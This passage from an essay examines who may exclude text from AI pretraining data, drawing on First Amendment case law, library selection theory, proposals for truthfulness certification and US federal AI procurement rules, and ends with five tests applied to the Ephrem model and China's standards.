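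Religious liberty also supports a right to exclude text. Communities of believers run schools and publish books on their own terms, and many now want the same for AI. If they aren't allowed to choose their own training text, they have to accept the defaults of a general model, which rarely mentions religion in everyday moral advice. But this doesn't show that a community needs to exclude text. Magisterium AI, for example, gives Catholic answers by retrieval, without removing anything from pretraining.

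The third argument concerns variety among models. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be truly neutral and describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to single answers, such as refusing, presenting several reasonable positions or admitting a slant. Others apply to a whole system, such as holding requests from left and right to the same standard. One applies to the whole market, where models with different leanings can offset one another even if each is biased.

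That last idea suits pretraining filters best, because a user can compare models whose builders left out different things. There is less variety now than you might expect from the number of brands. The pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had very similar political leanings, so a few deliberately different models would add variety. But that only helps people who know that the models differ and consult more than one.

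### How far Moody v. NetChoice reaches

American law strongly protects editorial choices. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. According to Justia's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because neither appeals court had properly analysed the challenge to the laws as a whole. But it also held that the laws interfere with protected speech, and that Texas could not justify its law by saying it wanted to correct the platforms' mix of viewpoints. Reason quotes the majority objecting that the Texas law would keep platforms from offering a feed that reflects their own views and priorities.

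A training corpus is also a compilation of other people's speech. If a state ordered developers to train on equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text, the developers could argue that it was interfering with their compilation, as Texas tried to do with Facebook's. The state could reply that Facebook shows its compilation to readers, while a corpus is raw material that nobody reads. On that view, the dispute depends on whether a model's answers are the developer's speech, which *Moody* did not decide.

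Lawyers also disagree about how much *Moody* protects on social media itself. The privacy group EPIC reads it narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*. EPIC says a majority agreed that the only unquestionably expressive activity is removing or demoting content that breaks a platform's own guidelines. Applied to training data, this reading would favour openly ideological builders such as Adams, whose written value system resembles an editorial guideline. A quality classifier that drops the bottom 40% of each topic might get less protection, because it enforces no message that anyone chose.

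In a passage of her concurring opinion reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that an algorithm remains protected when it carries out a human choice to exclude a message, even if it does most of the deleting alone. She was less sure about an owner who tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the judgement to the tool. Many current filters work roughly this way, since they are trained on a language model's judgements.

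Builders may also face claims about design. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that in 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective product design. The judge refused a new trial, finding that the verdict rested on design features rather than content. Someone harmed by advice from a model trained without mainstream medical texts might try a similar argument, though a missing viewpoint looks much more like content than an addictive feed does.

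*Moody* limits what governments may do to speakers, but it doesn't settle what builders owe their users. A builder with the legal right to filter can still mislead people by hiding the filtering.

### Who loses when the builder has a free hand

The argument from editorial freedom assumes that readers know whose publication they are reading, but users of a filtered model often don't know who shaped it. Dominion's and CALLM's developers advertise the models' religious sources but don't explain what, if anything, they left out. A company can also build a product on another company's model without telling its customers. Slanted answers seem to sway people, too. In another 2025 experiment by Fisher and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans who talked with a politically biased model moved towards its position, even when it leaned against their own party. The researchers created that bias with instructions,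 not a filter, but users of a filtered model would face the same problem.

Some people know about the filter but can't avoid it. A pupil uses the assistant that the school provides, and a benefit claimant deals with whatever model the agency bought. Hickok (2026) notes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that more than three million military and civilian personnel have access to GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that includes Grok. None of these people have consented to a model's limits in the way that an adult who buys a Catholic model has.

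Switching products to avoid an exclusion is harder because few organisations pretrain large models and many others build on them, as Qatar's Fanar 2.0 does on Google's Gemma. An exclusion from the original model's training data carries over to every product built on that model, and the later developers may not know about it. A dissatisfied user can't afford to pretrain a model, though a university or a church perhaps could.

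State pressure can also give the government a say in a private company's filtering, even without a law about training data. In early 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic, in what *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (Burr & Forman, 2026) calls a "very public breakup". *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見* (Yam News, 2026) reports that Trump called the company "woke" after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and ordered agencies to stop using them. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a security threat. The dispute was about permitted uses, not pretraining, but another company could conclude that angering the government is risky and quietly remove text that might provoke it.

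### The librarian and the censor

Librarians have long argued about a similar problem. No library can hold every book, so a librarian has to reject most of them, and a reader who wanted a rejected book is no better off than if a censor had banned it. In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the library scholar Lester Asheim considers several tests for distinguishing selection from censorship and finds most of them inadequate.

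He argues that how widely a ban applies can't be the test, because a small town's library may be the only source of books there. Literary quality and the author's sincerity don't work as tests either, because censors also appeal to them, and people tend to find a book better written when they agree with it. Motive does matter, but people describe their own motives generously.

Asheim answers that the selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while the censor looks for reasons to reject it. As a result, the selector judges the whole book on its contents and trusts readers. The censor condemns a book for isolated passages, may consider the author's politics or religion, and wants to protect readers from it.

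Some of this applies well to training data. C4's word list excluded pages for isolated words, the practice Asheim mocked when he wrote that "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". China's 5% rule filters text by its origin, excluding a harmless article because of other articles on the same site. But the C4 team and most builders of spam filters don't have a censor's purpose, so the habits Asheim describes can be signs of crude filtering as well as censorship.

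The presumption in favour of keeping a text is more useful, because in a classifier it can be expressed as a number. In the earlier invented example, a stricter threshold removed about 86 more harmless documents for each extra target it caught. A builder who accepts that trade-off is treating doubt as a reason to reject. An auditor who knew the threshold and the error rates could measure this without guessing at anyone's motives.

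A list of approved sources sounds like positive selection, but it usually discards far more text than a blocklist, as the estimates in *Apertus 1.5* showed. Such a list is therefore much closer to Asheim's censor if its owner assumes from the start that unlisted text is harmful.

The comparison with libraries fails because Asheim could assume that readers had a catalogue. A reader who can't find a book in it can ask why, or try another library. A model has no equivalent, so a user who asks about an excluded subject may get a confident guess or the one view left in the training data, with no sign that anything is missing.

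Asheim thought that librarians had to earn their readers' confidence. A builder can't do that if nobody can check the selection. Publishing the corpus helps only a little, because no one can read billions of pages. A tool for searching both the kept and the rejected text would give outsiders something like a library catalogue. Without one, they can't tell whether the builder is selecting or censoring, even if the builder knows.

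Asheim also described librarians who avoided some books because they expected complaints. He called this censorship because they weren't judging the books on their merits. An AI company that removes text from its training data to please an official is doing the same thing, even if the official never asked it to.

### When a body that judges truth is captured

An outside body, rather than a model's builders, could decide what is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on individual statements afterwards. The paper lists filtering the training corpus for truthfulness as one way to make a model more truthful.

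Evans and colleagues also explain how a body that certifies AI systems as truthful could go wrong. A government might appoint sympathetic judges to it, who would issue slanted rulings on a disputed subject. Later judges might follow those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems the body had certified, and the slant could outlast the government that introduced it. They warn that certification could even become a way to require "brainwashed" systems. A pretraining filter would make the error harder to reverse, because the next models would lack the text that contradicted it.

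Their main safeguard is to let an AI system express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the official body would probably consider it false. They regard a ban on expressing an opinion even with a caveat as a sign that the rules are going wrong. But a model can't express a dissenting opinion it never learned, so for the safeguard to work, builders would have to keep disputed text and label it. Minder and colleagues did something similar by inserting comments into documents and leaving the originals in place.

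Evans and colleagues also want rulings to rest on evidence rather than precedent, so that the body can reverse them. For training data, that requires someone to archive what the filter removed. Even then, a reversal wouldn't change the model until it was trained further.

Finally, they suggest having several bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. They admit that more bodies means more targets for capture. If each of five bodies has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, while the chance that three or more are captured is under 1%. So five bodies are much safer than one if removing a text takes a majority, but much more dangerous if any one of them can remove it alone. The independence is doubtful, since a government that can pressure one body can probably pressure the others.

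### The US government as a buyer

The US government has tried to influence models' politics through its purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (Associated Press, in The Star, 2025) described it as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape AI's ideological behaviour.

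Under the order, agencies may buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluations.

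Those principles seem reasonable, but the order's examples are not neutral. The only ideological dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both, and some claims about them are factual. A cautious vendor could respond by removing some of the text on such subjects from its training data, although the order doesn't ask for this and the truth-seeking principle counts against it. No vendor is publicly known to have done so.

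The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary card for the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
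- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these four has to include a list of training sources or a description of what the developer filtered out, so a vendor could remove every page on one side of a dispute and still supply them all.

Pretraining appears only in a longer list of information that an agency may request if it wants more assurance. The list includes pretraining activities that affect the factuality of the model's outputs, and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. A developer that had followed China's data standards would presumably have to disclose that if an agency asked. Hickok criticises the guidance for not requesting information about data sources and for relying on vendors' own evaluations. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and must do so before using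 an option to extend one.

Hickok also doubts that the administration applies its principles evenly. A coalition that included her organisation complained that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing, among other things, its claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The administration kept expanding Grok's use. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but the incident illustrates what Evans and colleagues feared, because the government that wrote the standard also decides when to enforce it.

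The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. An industry group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others called the draft hard to implement and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to Yam News. The final clause came close to that standard. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgements.

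The word "train" arguably brings pretraining within the clause, but only as a means to accurate answers. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Contractors must still supply documentation tied to the principles on request. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that people could understand "ideological content" very differently.

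The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause exempts fully open models, whose developers publish their training data, from some rules on foreign control. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own templates for applying the principles on 20 October and, in its memo, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The OMB guidance will expire in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

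A government has to choose what it buys, and a preference for accurate models is hard to fault. But its purchasing rules risk affecting people outside government. A vendor can easily write a separate system prompt for federal agencies but is unlikely to pretrain a separate model for them, so a rule that influenced pretraining would affect everyone who used the vendor's models.

### Sharing the decision

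BigScience, an international research project, tried in 2021 and 2022 to let speakers of each language choose the text. Its ROOTS corpus, which it used to train the BLOOM model, held 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% of the corpus came from sources that volunteers nominated, such as newspapers, archives and existing datasets. The rest came from a web crawl, with filters that fluent speakers helped set for each language. The project also built a tool that let people search the corpus for phrases.

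This procedure worked, since a fluent speaker can spot a badly chosen threshold or a page of machine-translated rubbish that an English-speaking engineer would miss. But the result depended on who took part. Three or more fluent participants could add a language if they committed to choosing sources and guiding the processing. German, Japanese and Russian were not among BLOOM's official languages. English still made up about 30% of the corpus, while the Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, made up well under 1%.

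The volunteers also had no mandate from the people whose languages they spoke. Most were researchers, and a French-speaking researcher doesn't represent French Catholics or French atheists. Dividing the work by language leaves disputes about belief unresolved within each language group. The approach is also hard to scale, since BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens and current models train on trillions.

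Developers could try the same method with religion by asking scholars of each tradition to supply training material. A model would then learn about Islam partly from texts that Muslim scholars consider representative, and less from critics of Islam and forum arguments. No large developer seems to have built a pretraining corpus this way. The hardest part would be choosing the scholars, because Sunni and Shia scholars would pick different texts, and former Muslims would want some that neither group would choose.

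The scholars could share a right to add text much more easily than a right to remove it. If ten communities each removed 5% of the documents, and their choices were unrelated, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the corpus would remain. The missing 40% would include each community's best arguments against the others. If the communities could only add text, nobody would lose anything, and the experiments on added text suggest that even a small amount can have a large effect.

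### Five tests, applied to Ephrem and to China's standards

These arguments suggest five tests for whether someone is entitled to exclude text from a model:

- **Disclosure.** Users can find out what kinds of text are missing before they rely on the model.
- **Stated reasons.** The builder explains the rule precisely enough for someone who disagrees with it to check whether a removal fits it.
- **Appeal.** Someone outside the organisation can get a mistaken removal reversed, at least in the next version.
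- **Alternatives.** Users can switch to a model without the same exclusion, at a price they can afford.
- **Scale of dependence.** Few people rely on the model for important decisions without having chosen it.

Ephrem and China's standards make a useful comparison because both exclude text on purpose, and people have described both in public.

| Test | Ephrem | China's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Sanders has described the aim and method, but not a full list of sources | Published rules, but no duty to publish filtering records |
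| Stated reasons | Fidelity to Catholic teaching, which anyone can read | Safety, with no explanation of why accurate criticism is unsafe |
| Appeal | No formal route known, though bishops have influence | No route known for the author of an excluded site |
| Alternatives | Any general model | Mostly other services under the same rules |
| Scale of dependence | None yet, since release is planned for 2027 | Users of public chatbots across the mainland |

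China's standards list 31 risks and give exact pass marks, which is more than most Western companies publish about their filters. But this helps Chinese users very little, because a published rule is mainly useful to people who can challenge it or go elsewhere. Ephrem discloses less than China does, but this matters less while dissatisfied customers can switch to another app.

The five tests therefore shouldn't count equally. The more people depend on a model, and the harder it is for them to switch to another, the more its builder should disclose and the more chance it should give them to appeal its decisions. By that standard, a large AI company that keeps its pretraining filters secret deserves more criticism than Longbeard does, even if the company's filters don't reflect a worldview.

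The same model can also be acceptable in one setting and not in another. If a Catholic school made Ephrem the only assistant its pupils could use, the children wouldn't have chosen it and couldn't switch to another. The school would then have to give parents a list of the subjects on which Ephrem's training data covered only one side, and pupils would need access to a general model for those subjects.
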